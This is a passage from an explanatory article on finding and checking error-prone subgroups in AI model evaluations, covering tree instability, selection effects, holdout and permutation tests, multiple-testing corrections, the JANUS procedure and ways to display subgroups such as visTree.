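The tree can change even when the data stay the same, because cross-validation divides them at random. Zhang and colleagues used records of 48,909 people from a screening trial to look for differences in the AUC of a lung-cancer risk model. They ran the procedure with 1,000 random seeds, which changed only how cross-validation divided the data.

For 70% of the seeds, the tree had no splits, and Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model's AUC did not differ much between subgroups. But someone who ran the analysis only once would have had a 30% chance of getting a tree with subgroups, and could not have told from that tree that another seed would probably remove them.

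Breiman's explanation is that when a method is unstable, its estimated prediction error jumps around as the model gets larger or smaller, which makes the best size hard to identify. He demonstrated this with regression models, but pruning a tree in CART involves the same choice of size.

Repeating the analysis with many random seeds and reporting how often each tree appears is an easy precaution. Zhang and colleagues also did this for COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported the most frequent tree. For specificity (the share of people without a new arrest whom the score classifies correctly), that tree split only on age and number of prior offences. Choosing the most frequent tree stops one seed from determining the result, but a different sample of defendants could still produce another tree.

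### Fewer, larger leaves

A leaf that holds many examples depends less on any few of them. *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression* (2019) derives a measure of a tree's stability that depends on how many leaves the tree has. In their software experiments, Rayegan and colleagues found that deeper trees led to better configurations but were less stable.

However, larger leaves can hide small groups, and a minimum leaf size close to a group's size can even make the tree less stable. If the minimum were 80, nearly half of bootstrap samples would contain too few of the assistant's 80 long non-English questions for the tree to separate them at 800 words.

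A stricter penalty for each split has a similar cost. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties in their version of the method that uses one:

| Penalty | Split when there were no subgroups | Recovered the four-subgroup tree | Pairs grouped correctly, four subgroups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12.3% | 8.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 49% |
| Logarithm of the test-set size | 1.7% | 0.4% | 37% |

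The strictest penalty nearly eliminated false splits, but in the four-subgroup setting, 89% of the trees it produced left out at least one relevant covariate. Stability alone is not a good reason to choose a penalty, because a tree that never splits is perfectly stable.

### Coarser cuts

The evaluator can also limit the thresholds that the tree can use. If cuts were allowed only at multiples of 200 words, the tree could split at 800 but not at 700, and small changes in the data would move the threshold less often. The description would also be easier to remember, and length would have less of an advantage over language when the tree chooses a feature to split on.

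Limiting the tree to round-number thresholds loses little if failures rise gradually with length. Even if the evaluator had allowed a cut at 700 words but not at 800, the saving would have fallen only from 13.3 to 12.9. But if failures jump at a particular length, coarse cuts can put questions from both sides of the jump in the same group. Some of the added stability is also artificial, because the evaluator chose the possible thresholds in advance. It therefore helps to fit the tree with fine cuts first and look at the histogram of thresholds.

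### Choosing one tree from many

An evaluator can also fit many trees and keep the one most similar to the others. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measures the distance between two trees by finding the best match between their paths, then uses these distances to identify the most stable trees in a collection. The evaluator still gets a single tree with readable groups. But if half the trees split on words and half on characters, choosing one tree hides the disagreement, so the evaluator should report the selection frequencies too.

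### Averaging many trees

An ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1994) fitted trees to bootstrap samples and averaged their predictions, and found that this could make predictions substantially more accurate. He called instability the "vital element" because averaging helps when the trees differ. Random forests make the trees differ more by choosing each split from only some of the covariates.

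For example, suppose one tree splits the assistant's questions at 700 words and another at 800. For a 750-word question, the first predicts an error rate of 37.3% and the second 13.3%. Their average is 25.3%, close to the actual 24% for questions between 700 and 800 words. Each tree alone is wrong by more than 10 percentage points because it groups these questions with either the longer or the shorter ones.

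Zhang and colleagues estimated how a model's squared error varied with ten covariates, using single trees, random forests, and gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. Both ensembles beat the single tree in all 1,000 simulations. They also beat it in all 100 random divisions of the lung-screening data, for each of four risk models.

The drawback of an ensemble is that it has no leaves for a team to investigate, only an estimated error rate for each question. *Causal Interaction Trees* (Yang, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2020) makes the same point about medical treatments, where ensembles produce "black-box individualized prediction models" instead of subgroups that doctors can interpret. Extracting rules from the forest, as AFISP does, is one way to get readable groups back.

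An evaluator can use a single tree to describe the groups and a forest to check them. If the forest's estimated failure rate rises gradually between 600 and 1,000 words, the evaluator should report that failures become more common with length and treat the tree's 800-word threshold as approximate.

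## How can one tell whether a subgroup found by the tree is real?

The most direct way to tell whether a subgroup is real is to fix its definition and then measure its error rate on examples that weren't used to find it. A stability check is not enough, because its resampled datasets all come from the same original examples. If chance put a few extra failures among the long non-English questions, most resamples contain them too, so the leaf keeps reappearing with the same exaggerated error rate.

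### Why the worst leaf usually looks worse than it is

The invented assistant's worst leaf had 48 failures in 80 questions. Suppose the evaluator collects 1,000 fresh questions of the same kind and applies the same rule, "non-English and longer than 800 words". The table gives a Wilson interval for each result, a standard margin of error for a share:

| | Questions in the leaf | Failed | Error rate | 95% interval |
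|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original questions | 80 | 48 | 60% | 49% to 70% |
| Fresh questions | 76 | 34 | 45% | 34% to 56% |

Both rows use the same calculation, but only the second interval is valid evidence. A 95% interval should contain the true error rate in 95% of repeated samples, provided that nobody used the outcomes to choose the group. In the original data, the failures determined where the tree split on length, whether it then split by language, and which leaf the evaluator called the worst. The rule already existed when it was applied to the fresh data, so the failures there could not influence which questions it selected.

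The fresh result shows that the subgroup is real. If these questions failed at the overall rate of 20%, 34 or more failures in 76 would occur about once in a million tries. The best estimate of the subgroup's error rate is now 45%. Pooling the two samples would give 82 failures in 156, or 53%, but the exaggerated rate in the first sample inflates that figure.

The 15-point fall does not measure the size of the selection effect, because two samples of this size with the same true error rate would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. The selection effect is an average tendency, and it grows with the number of groups searched. If ten separate groups of 80 questions all have a true error rate of 20%, the worst will have an observed error rate of about 27% on average. With 100 such groups, it will be about 32%.

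*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) explains why a tree overstates the differences between the groups it finds, using a rule that splits the data only when the difference between two groups exceeds a limit. The observed difference is right on average across all samples, but too large on average across the samples in which the rule makes the split. For example, if the true difference is 10 points, the standard error of the observed difference is 5 points and the limit is 10 points, the observed difference will average about 14 points when the rule makes the split. A tree also tends to put examples with unusually high outcomes in the same leaf, which makes the leaf's average more extreme than it would be in new data.

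Resampling does not correct this well. In an appendix to *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten tested a method that uses bootstrap samples to estimate how much to widen the intervals. They simulated data with no real subgroups and aimed for 90% of the intervals to contain the true average, but only 54% to 75% did. The method underestimates the exaggeration because a bootstrap sample shares many observations with the original data, so the groups a tree finds in the sample also look extreme in the original data.

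### Holding examples back

An evaluator who cannot collect fresh questions can split the existing ones into a discovery set and a holdout set. Athey and Imbens call an estimate "honest" if it is calculated from different data than those used to build the tree. In their simulations of treatment effects, 90% intervals calculated from the data used to build the tree covered the true value 74% to 89% of the time, depending on the method and setting. Honest intervals covered it 89% to 92% of the time.

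This check works for any kind of tree and for pass/fail outcomes, losses and harm scores, as long as the examples are independent and the two sets come from the same source. However, it only confirms that the recorded failures recur, so it cannot reveal a judge's consistent mistakes.

Honest trees have less data for each stage. Athey and Imbens compared honest trees, which used 500 observations for the structure and 500 for the estimates, with trees that used all 1,000 for both. With their preferred method, the trees that reused the data had 7% to 24% less squared error. An evaluator who uses honest trees gives up some accuracy to get confidence intervals that contain the true value as often as stated.

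If the invented assistant's evaluator had divided the original 1,000 questions in half, the discovery set would have contained only about 40 long non-English questions. Splitting the long questions by language would then have saved about 2.4, barely above the minimum of 2, instead of 4.7. The tree would have missed the leaf in roughly one random division in three. When it did find the leaf, the holdout set would also have contained only about 40 questions from it, so the interval around an error rate of 45% would have run from about 31% to 60%.

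Small leaves are especially hard to check. Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* that sample splitting can leave some parts of a tree with no holdout examples. If a leaf has none, an evaluator can report only that it is unchecked.

A holdout set also works only once. If the evaluator looks at the holdout results, changes the minimum leaf size and tries again, they have used the holdout set to choose the tree, and the next check on that set will be too favourable.

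### Shuffling the outcomes and refitting the tree

Conditional inference trees use a permutation test to choose each covariate. An evaluator can apply the same idea to the whole search, to see what it finds when there is nothing to find. They shuffle the 200 failures among the 1,000 questions and grow a new tree with the same settings. They record its best saving and repeat the whole procedure, say, 999 times:

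p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with a saving at least as large as the real one) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If no shuffled tree matches the real saving of 13.3, the p-value is 0.001. Refitting the whole tree is essential because it repeats the search over every covariate and threshold. Testing only the 800-word cut on shuffled outcomes would not account for the search having selected that cut from hundreds.

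This test uses all the data and needs no new responses from the model. It assumes that every question would be equally likely to fail if the covariates did not matter. It also tests only the claim that no covariate is related to failure. Since length is strongly related to failure, the test would reject that claim even if language made no difference.

To check the split by language, the evaluator can shuffle the 100 failures among the 250 long questions and regrow only that branch. A saving of 4.7 would appear in at most about one in a thousand shuffles. This second test is approximate, because the same failures were also used to decide which questions counted as long. Neither test corrects the leaf's 60% error rate, which can still be an overestimate.

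### Correcting for many tests

The more groups an evaluator tests, the more likely it is that at least one group will look significant by chance. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. A subgroup search can easily run hundreds of tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

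p-value ≤ q × rank / number of tests

where q is the chosen limit. It reports that finding and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose ten tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.021 and 0.035, and the other six are all above 0.2. With q at 10%, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure reports all four. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.005, reports only one.

Both methods require the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when someone is exploring results interactively. Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing. The evaluator starts with a budget for false positives, spends some of it on each test, and earns more whenever a test is significant. Slice Finder's "best-foot-forward" policy spends the entire budget on each test. This makes sense if the most promising groups come first, and Slice Finder tests groups with fewer conditions and more examples before the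 others. But an early test that isn't significant can leave little or nothing for a small but serious subgroup later in the list.

In Chung and colleagues' experiment on census data, alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the real groups than Bonferroni, but also more false ones. Alpha-investing was slightly more accurate overall than the other two, but its main advantage was that it worked interactively.

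These corrections work only if each test is valid on its own, and an ordinary test of a leaf is not valid on the data used to build the tree. It is safer to apply them to the holdout results. This also leaves far fewer tests to correct for, because the evaluator tests only the assistant's three leaves instead of the hundreds of cuts the algorithm tried.

### Adjusting the intervals for the search

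Selective inference uses all the data both to build the tree and to measure its groups, then adjusts the result to account for the tree having searched the same data to find those groups. *Tree-Values* does this by comparing the observed result only with results that would have led CART to form the same groups.

In one of the paper's examples, the averages on the two sides of a split differ by 14.9. The method varies this difference while keeping everything else about the data fixed, and checks whether CART would still make the split. CART would make it for differences between 1.8 and 19.8 in the observed direction, or between 0.9 and 34.9 in the other direction. The p-value is the chance that a difference within these ranges would be at least 14.9 if the two sides had the same true average.

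Neufeld, Gao and Witten simulated thousands of datasets with 200 observations each, and compared the results with ordinary 95% intervals. "Level" is the number of splits leading to the group:

| Level | Group average: ordinary | Group average: selective | Difference across the split: ordinary | Difference across the split: selective |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 89% | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 65% | 95% | 41% | 95% |
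| 3 | 71% | 95% | 55% | 95% |

The ordinary intervals were worst for groups below the first split. The assistant's 60% leaf is at level 2, which is another reason to distrust its first interval. Sample splitting achieved about 92% coverage in the same test. It fell slightly short because the target was the average for all the examples in the group, including those used to build the tree. The shortfall matters little to an evaluator who wants the error rate on future questions.

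Selective inference can produce extremely wide intervals. This happens when a slightly smaller difference would have produced another tree, because the data then contain little information that the search hasn't already used. It will happen often, since near ties between splits are common.

Bakshi and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a small random number to each possible split's score before choosing the best. The choice then depends a little less on the data, which leaves more information for measuring the groups. They compared their method with the older *Tree-Values* method on depression scores, which range from 0 to 27. With 300 patients, the intervals averaged 20.5 points wide using *Tree-Values* and 9.3 using theirs. With 225 patients, the averages were 80.5 and 12.4, so the *Tree-Values* intervals were about three times as wide as the whole scale. The two methods' trees predicted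 about equally well. However, two evaluators who draw different random numbers can get different trees from the same data.

Both methods assume that outcomes are independent and normally distributed, but pass/fail results are not normally distributed. In simulations, the *Tree-Values* test worked approximately when half the outcomes were failures, but not when 10% were. The invented assistant's 20% error rate falls between the two, so its evaluator should run their own simulation before relying on this method. The calculations also assume that the pruning penalty was fixed in advance, so they don't account for choosing it by cross-validation on the same data. For most pass/fail evaluations, a holdout set is simpler and safer.

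### When examples are not independent

Many evaluation sets contain variants of the same question. Suppose that the 1,000 questions came from 100 templates, each with ten versions that differ only in names and numbers. If the assistant misunderstands one template, it will probably fail most of the ten versions. A random division would put some of these versions in the discovery set and others in the holdout set, so the failure would appear to repeat on new data even though the evaluator had only tested the same mistake twice.

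The solution is to keep all versions of a template in the same set, and to do the same with questions about one document or translations of one question. In a permutation test, the evaluator should shuffle each template's outcomes as a block, which is simplest when all templates have the same number of versions.

Related examples also make ordinary intervals too narrow. A common correction is

effective number of examples = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

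where m is the number of versions per template and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 76 fresh questions were four versions each of 19 templates, and ρ were 0.5, they would be worth only about 30 independent questions. The interval for the error rate would widen from 34–56% to about 29–62%. The subgroup would still look worse than average, but with much less certainty about how much.

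### JANUS: comparing real patterns with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (June 2026) tested a complete procedure, called JANUS, on results from a language model. JANUS checks a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", instead of growing a tree. It works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. Calculate each property's lift on the discovery set.
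3. Create decoys by taking properties from the list and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the examples. A decoy has the same number of "yes" examples as the original, but any link with the errors is due to chance.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for the size of the lift at which the estimated share of false findings is no more than 10%.
5. Recalculate the lift on the holdout set for each property that passed. Confirm the property if the lift has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

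The estimate in step 4 is

estimated false share = (number of properties / number of decoys) × decoys that pass / properties that pass

For example, if 10 of 200 decoys (5%) pass a threshold, then about 0.5 out of ten useless properties would be expected to pass by chance. If six of the ten real properties pass the same threshold, the estimated share of false findings among those six is 0.5 / 6, or about 8%.

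The researchers first built a test with one known source of difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, had to find renewal codes in documents made of linked tables. It answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, while others needed a chain of three. The error rate was 7.5% for one lookup and 65% for three. In several errors, the model returned a code from partway along the chain.

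JANUS confirmed six patterns:

| Property | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long chain | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusingly similar rows | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain and confusingly similar rows | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and flattened tables | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | −25 | −30 |

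The three largest lifts all shrank on the holdout set, while the three smallest grew. The selection effect would produce this, since the largest lifts are the most likely to be partly due to chance. But the first five patterns overlap heavily, so they are closer to one confirmation than to five. The last pattern is a group with fewer errors than the rest.

The list also depended on how the results were split into the two sets. When the researchers split the same results in 200 different ways, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern every time, but the combination of three properties only 132 times.

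JANUS then confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, LongBench v2 and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. On LongBench v2, SliceLine found a group with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. That group combined three conditions, but JANUS tested properties separately, so an evaluator should treat the group as untested rather than refuted.

A separate analysis of LongBench v2 gives a clearer example of a pattern that mostly disappeared on the holdout set. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction on the discovery set. Only one, having many names of people, places and other entities in the question, exceeded the decoy threshold. Its lift was −36 points on the discovery set but −5 points on the holdout set. Its discovery p-value of 0.008 looks convincing on its own, but the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 tests raised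 it to 0.28.

### How often JANUS is wrong

The researchers also measured how often JANUS reports patterns that do not exist and misses ones that do. For false reports, they shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any confirmed pattern had to be false. For missed patterns, they simulated audits of the same size in which one property truly raised the error rate from 40% to 55%:

| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
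|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Discovery / holdout questions | 80 / 80 | 75 / 75 | 55 / 60 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Confirmed patterns | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| JANUS confirms a false pattern | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg does so | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| JANUS confirms the true 15-point difference | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| True difference needed for about 80% | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

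With the same 10% limit and holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg also selected the same six patterns in the linked-table test and none on the benchmarks, so these results give no reason to prefer decoys. For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, an evaluator can calculate exact p-values and use those instead.

The LongBench v2 audit had the most false reports partly because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. Each decoy that passes adds 0.41 to the expected number of chance findings, so a single property can stay within the 10% limit only if it beats every decoy. With 41 useless properties, at least one often does. In a paired experiment, increasing the decoys to 1,000 reduced false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

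Much of the protection against false patterns came from the holdout check. Before the check, JANUS had selected at least one false pattern in 23% of the LongBench v2 simulations. But the 10-point minimum introduces a small selection effect. If a true 15-point difference passes the check with 80 holdout questions, the reported holdout lift will average about 21 points. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the holdout result for every candidate, including those that fail the check.

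Applying JANUS to a tree's leaves would require three sets of examples. The rules for JANUS forbid using errors from the discovery or holdout set to propose the properties, so the evaluator would have to grow the tree on a separate set. Testing the leaves directly on a single holdout set is simpler. Nobody has shown how JANUS performs on related examples such as template variants.

### What it means to find nothing

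If an audit confirms no differences, it rules out only those it was likely to detect. The LongBench v2 audit had less than a 4% chance of confirming a lone 15-point difference, so its result provides almost no evidence about differences of that size. It is reasonable evidence against a lone 47-point difference in one of the listed properties, because JANUS would probably have detected it. It provides no evidence about properties that were not on the list.

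A confidence interval shows how large a difference the holdout data leave possible, which the word "nonsignificant" does not. Suppose 40 holdout questions have a property, 40 do not, and both groups have an error rate of 40%. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points.

To plan an audit that can detect a 15-point difference, an evaluator can use a standard approximation for the number of holdout examples:

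n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ is the error rate in the subgroup, p₀ is the error rate elsewhere, and π is the subgroup's share of the examples. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level for one subgroup chosen beforehand:

| Error rates compared | Subgroup's share | Holdout examples needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 55% and 40% | 50% | 340 |
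| 35% and 20% | 8% | 1,050 |
| 35% and 20% | 50% | 270 |

JANUS needs more examples because a pattern has to pass two stages. *Measurement Under Selection* gives a similar formula for the holdout stage, which implies that 280 holdout examples would give the 15-point difference in the first row an 80% chance of exceeding the 10-point minimum. But the discovery stage is the main obstacle in small audits. With ten properties, a single real one can pass only if no more than 1% of the decoys match its lift. A rough calculation suggests that an 80% chance of passing both stages requires about 650 discovery and 640 holdout examples, or nearly 1,300 in total, whereas the linked-table audit had 160.

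The 10-point minimum also limits what more data can achieve. An evaluator would need about 1,700 holdout examples for a true 12-point difference to have an 80% chance of passing that check. A true 10-point difference would pass only about half the time, no matter how many examples they collected.

The last two rows of the table suggest that an evaluator can check a small leaf with fewer questions by choosing how many of them match its rule. In a random sample, only 8% of the questions would be long and non-English, so most of the 1,050 would add little information about the leaf. If the evaluator can write or collect new questions for this purpose, 135 that match the rule and 135 that do not would be enough to detect the same difference.

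## How can the subgroups be displayed?

Evaluators can display subgroups as a tree diagram, as a small plot for each leaf, or as a list of error rates with intervals. A tree diagram shows exact thresholds but not whether a group is unusual. The leaf plots usually have no intervals, and a list of error rates doesn't show how outcomes vary within a group.

### The tree diagram

A tree diagram starts with a box for the whole dataset. Two branches lead down from it, with labels such as "800 words or fewer" and "more than 800 words", and each ends in another box that may branch again. The boxes at the bottom are the leaves, which usually show the number of examples and their average outcome.

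Readers can easily place a new example in this layout by following the branches. The layout is less useful for describing who or what is in a leaf, and Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson give two reasons.

One problem is that readers can't tell from a threshold alone whether a group is extreme or ordinary. "More than 800 words" could describe half of all questions or one in a hundred. For the invented assistant, it describes the longest quarter of questions, which a reader can work out from the first two boxes. Working this out is harder further down the tree. The diagram shows that 80 of the 250 long questions are non-English, but not that 30% of all questions are, so the reader can't tell whether that share is unusual. The problem is worse for scores without familiar units. Few people would know how to interpret a "liking" score below −13.4, which is a real split in one of Venkatasubramaniam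 and Wolfson's trees.

The other reason is that a tree can cut the same covariate several times, and the reader has to combine the cuts. In a study of eating habits by Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues, the path to one leaf has four conditions:

1. Snack calories of 798 or less
2. Snack calories above 340
3. Hunger score of 7 or less
4. Snack calories above 627

The fourth condition makes the second redundant, so the leaf contains people with a hunger score of 7 or less who eat between 627 and 798 calories of snacks. That range runs from the 89th to the 92nd percentile, so it includes only about 3% of the study's 226 participants, or roughly seven people. The paper suggests that this group might benefit from fewer opportunities to snack, which is a lot to conclude from so few people. A reader who saw only the thresholds would not know how small the group is.

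Some software adds plots to the diagram. At each split, the dtreeviz package draws a histogram of the covariate and marks the threshold with a small triangle, so the reader can see whether the threshold falls in the middle of the data or far out at one end (KDnuggets, *Beautiful decision tree visualizations with dtreeviz*, 2021). For numeric outcomes, dtreeviz also plots every outcome in each leaf, according to Parr's *Visualizing and interpreting decision trees* (2023). *How to visualize decision trees*, by Parr and Grover, describes an option to draw only the path to one leaf, which helps when the full tree is large, though the reader still has to combine the thresholds when a path splits on the same covariate more than once.

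### Microsoft's error tree

Microsoft's error analysis tool displays subgroups as boxes in a tree diagram. A darker red box has a higher error rate, a fuller box has higher error coverage, and a thicker line leading to a box means that it contains more examples.

For the invented assistant, the long non-English questions would have the darkest box, about a quarter full, at the end of a thin line. The short questions would have a pale box, half full, at the end of a thick line. The short questions account for 100 failures and the long non-English ones for 48, so a reader who looked only at colour would miss the subgroup with more failures.

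A leaf's error rate is easy to confuse with its number of errors. A Microsoft tutorial about a model that predicts hospital readmissions follows the darkest path to the leaf with the highest error rate, then describes it as the group with "the highest number of incorrect predictions". The leaf with the highest error rate may not have the most errors. The tutorial also encourages users to try minimum leaf sizes from 1 to 100 and watch the tree change. At a minimum of 1, a single failed record could become a dark red leaf.

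Colour is a poor way to show the most important number. *A critical review of graphics for subgroup analyses in clinical trials* (Ballarini, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a colour scale as one of the least accurate ways to represent a quantity. Readers most accurately compare values plotted as points along a common axis.

Microsoft researchers Nushi and Ghosh Peshawaria (2023), in *Responsible AI Mitigations and Tracker*, used the tool on a small demonstration model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000:

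| Group | Error rate |
|---|---:|
| Everyone | 21.1% |
| Married people | 38.9% |
| Married people with more than 11 years of education | 58.1% |

The 58.1% applies only to people who meet both conditions, not to everyone with more than 11 years of education. The comparison with the overall rate also understates the gap. In the similar census data that Chung and colleagues used, husbands and wives made up about 46% of the records. If the share was the same here, the model's error rate for everyone else was only about 6%.

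The tree shows only where the errors are, so it can't support the article's description of the tree's conditions as the "main drivers of model errors". Nushi and Ghosh Peshawaria hypothesize that the errors come from a difference in the data. Most people in the data earn less than $50,000, but most of the married people with more than 11 years of education earn more. The two tested this hypothesis by changing the balance of high and low earners in the training data. Adding high earners only among married people improved the model's results for them without worsening its results for unmarried people. Balancing the two groups separately reduced accuracy for unmarried people by 9%. These experiments are better evidence about the cause than the tree, and they suggest that marriage matters partly because it is correlated with income.

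*Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021), an earlier post about the tool, describes a similar model with an error rate of 23.65% overall but 96.77% in one deep leaf, which contained married people with a capital gain above 4,401 and more than 12 years of education. The post doesn't give the group's size, but the smallest that fits this rate is 31 people, with 30 errors. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a group that small would run from 84% to 99%, and even that would be too optimistic if the same data were used to find the group. The model probably does fail often on these people, but two decimal places suggest far more precision than the data could provide.

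The tool also has a heatmap, which shows the error rate for each combination of values of one or two covariates that the user chooses. For the assistant, a heatmap of length and language would have four cells, including one for short non-English questions, which the three-leaf tree combines with short English ones. But the user has to know which covariates to choose, so the heatmap works best for checking a suspicion or following up on a tree.

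### visTree: one panel for each leaf

visTree replaces the branches with a grid of subgroup panels. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and the package manual, Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson (2018), *Visualization of Subgroups for Decision Trees*, followed a year later. The program makes each panel as follows:

1. It follows the tree from the top to one leaf and collects the conditions along the way.
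2. It merges all the conditions on the same covariate into one range.
3. It converts the ends of each range into percentiles of the whole dataset.
4. It draws a histogram of the outcomes in the leaf and a vertical line at their mean. The title gives the mean and the number of examples.
5. It draws a coloured bar over the histogram for each covariate. The bar's position and length show which percentiles the range covers.

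The 2021 paper on visTree uses a tree that predicts how many calories people in the eating study consume in a day. "Liking" and "food reinforcement" are scores from laboratory tests of how people respond to food:

| People | Conditions in the tree | The same conditions as percentiles |
|---:|---|---|
| 86 | Liking −13.4 or below; hunger 10 or below | Lowest 40% for liking; lowest 92% for hunger |
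| 22 | Liking above −13.4; reinforcement 0.11 or below; hunger 10 or below | Highest 60% for liking; lowest 20% for reinforcement; lowest 92% for hunger |
| 104 | Liking above −13.4; reinforcement above 0.11; hunger 10 or below | Highest 60% for liking; highest 80% for reinforcement; lowest 92% for hunger |
| 14 | Hunger above 10 | Highest 8% for hunger |

Someone who didn't know the hunger scale might take "above 10" to include moderately hungry people. The panel shows the group as a short bar at the far right, so the reader can see that it is extreme. The group contains 14 people, or 6% of the sample, which is slightly less than the percentile suggests, perhaps because several people scored exactly 10.

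Long bars are also useful because they show which conditions exclude hardly anyone. "Hunger 10 or below" appears in three of the four definitions, but its bar covers almost the whole width of the panel. A tree diagram would give that condition the same prominence as the split on liking.

For the invented assistant, the length bar for the worst leaf would cover the top quarter of the panel. Languages have no order and therefore no percentiles, so for language the panel could instead show that 30% of all questions are non-English.

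Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson consider the bars more important than the histogram. The main contribution of visTree was to make the definition of each group easier to understand, since standard software for conditional inference trees already draws a box plot of the outcomes in each leaf.

*Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) also plots subgroups by the values of a covariate. It draws several groups of patients along a numeric scale such as total cholesterol, with heart-disease patients on one side of the axis and everyone else on the other. An evaluator could plot the assistant's questions by length in the same way, with failures above the axis and passes below it.

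### What visTree leaves out

visTree still prints the thresholds on the bars, so a reader can still mistake them for exact boundaries. By default it rounds them to one decimal place, which would turn the reinforcement threshold of 0.11 into 0.1. An evaluator who wants to apply the rule to new examples should get the threshold from the tree.

Percentiles also depend on the dataset. If the people who built the assistant's test set deliberately included many long questions, the longest quarter of the test might correspond to the longest 5% of real questions. Percentiles can also depend on how they are calculated. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues place the same cut, 340 snack calories, at the 50th percentile in one group's description and the 58th in another's. A panel should state which examples the percentiles refer to.

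The more serious omission is uncertainty. The package has options for colours, text sizes, axes and a smooth curve over the histogram, but none for an interval or a measure of stability. *Tree-Values* analyses the same eating data with a tree diagram that prints a p-value at each split and a confidence interval for each group. It finds that the groups identified by CART do not differ significantly from one another. The visTree panels for these data do not show this, so a reader could take the differences to be well established.

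The layout fits at most ten panels. Venkatasubramaniam and Wolfson recommend keeping the tree small, and Nembrini independently suggests that people are less willing to interpret a tree with more than ten leaves. An evaluator with a larger tree can set visTree to plot only selected leaves, but should report how many they left out and how they chose which to plot.

With separate panels, the reader also can't see which leaves came from the same split, or that the tree split on length before language. One solution is to show the tree in one panel and the details of its leaves in another, as in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019).

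### When does a distribution add information?

A distribution is most useful when outcomes are graded, because very different groups can have the same mean. Suppose two groups of 50 responses have these harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Harm score | Responses in group A | Responses in group B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Mean** | **2** | **2** |

Suppose every response in group A is mildly harmful, while most responses in group B are harmless but a fifth receive the maximum harm score. A safety team would probably investigate group B first, and a histogram of each group's scores would show the cluster of severe responses that makes it more urgent.

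CART could not separate these groups because their means are equal, so both could end up in the same leaf. A histogram of that leaf would have three separate peaks, a sign that it mixes different kinds of response. The evaluator could then fit a second tree with "harm score of 8 or more" as the outcome. Group B would have a rate of 20% and group A a rate of 0%.

The StrongREJECT score has a similar problem because it gives every refusal a 0. A mean of 0.125 could come from a model that refuses 80% of requests and scores 0.625 on the rest, or from one that never refuses but always gives vague, unconvincing answers that score 0.125. The first model needs to refuse more consistently, while the second may not be useful to anyone.

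A histogram of a small group could look quite different in another sample. The one for the hungriest group in the eating study, for example, is based on 14 people. With so few examples, it is better to plot each outcome as a dot, so that the reader can see how little data there is.

For pass/fail outcomes, a histogram has only two bars. For the assistant's worst leaf, these would be 48 failures and 32 passes, which is another way of showing its 60% error rate. An interval around that rate also shows how uncertain it is. The interval would be wider for 6 failures in 10 questions, even though the bars would have the same proportions.

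Repeated runs can also make a distribution useful. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 80 questions five times, and 60% of all runs fail. The table shows two ways this could happen:

| Failed runs out of 5 | Same questions always fail | Every question fails 60% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 32 questions | 1 question |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 28 |
| 4 | 0 | 21 |
| 5 | 48 | 6 |

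In the first case, asking again would never help, and the team should look for what the 48 questions have in common. In the second, a user who asked again would have a 40% chance of a correct answer each time. The team still has to base the interval for the group's error rate on the 80 questions, not the 400 runs.

A subgroup's panel can also show types of failure, because visTree draws a bar chart when the outcome has several categories. The bars could separate wrong answers from refusals and answers in the wrong language, but they would be inaccurate if the failures were mislabeled.

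### Error rates along a numeric covariate

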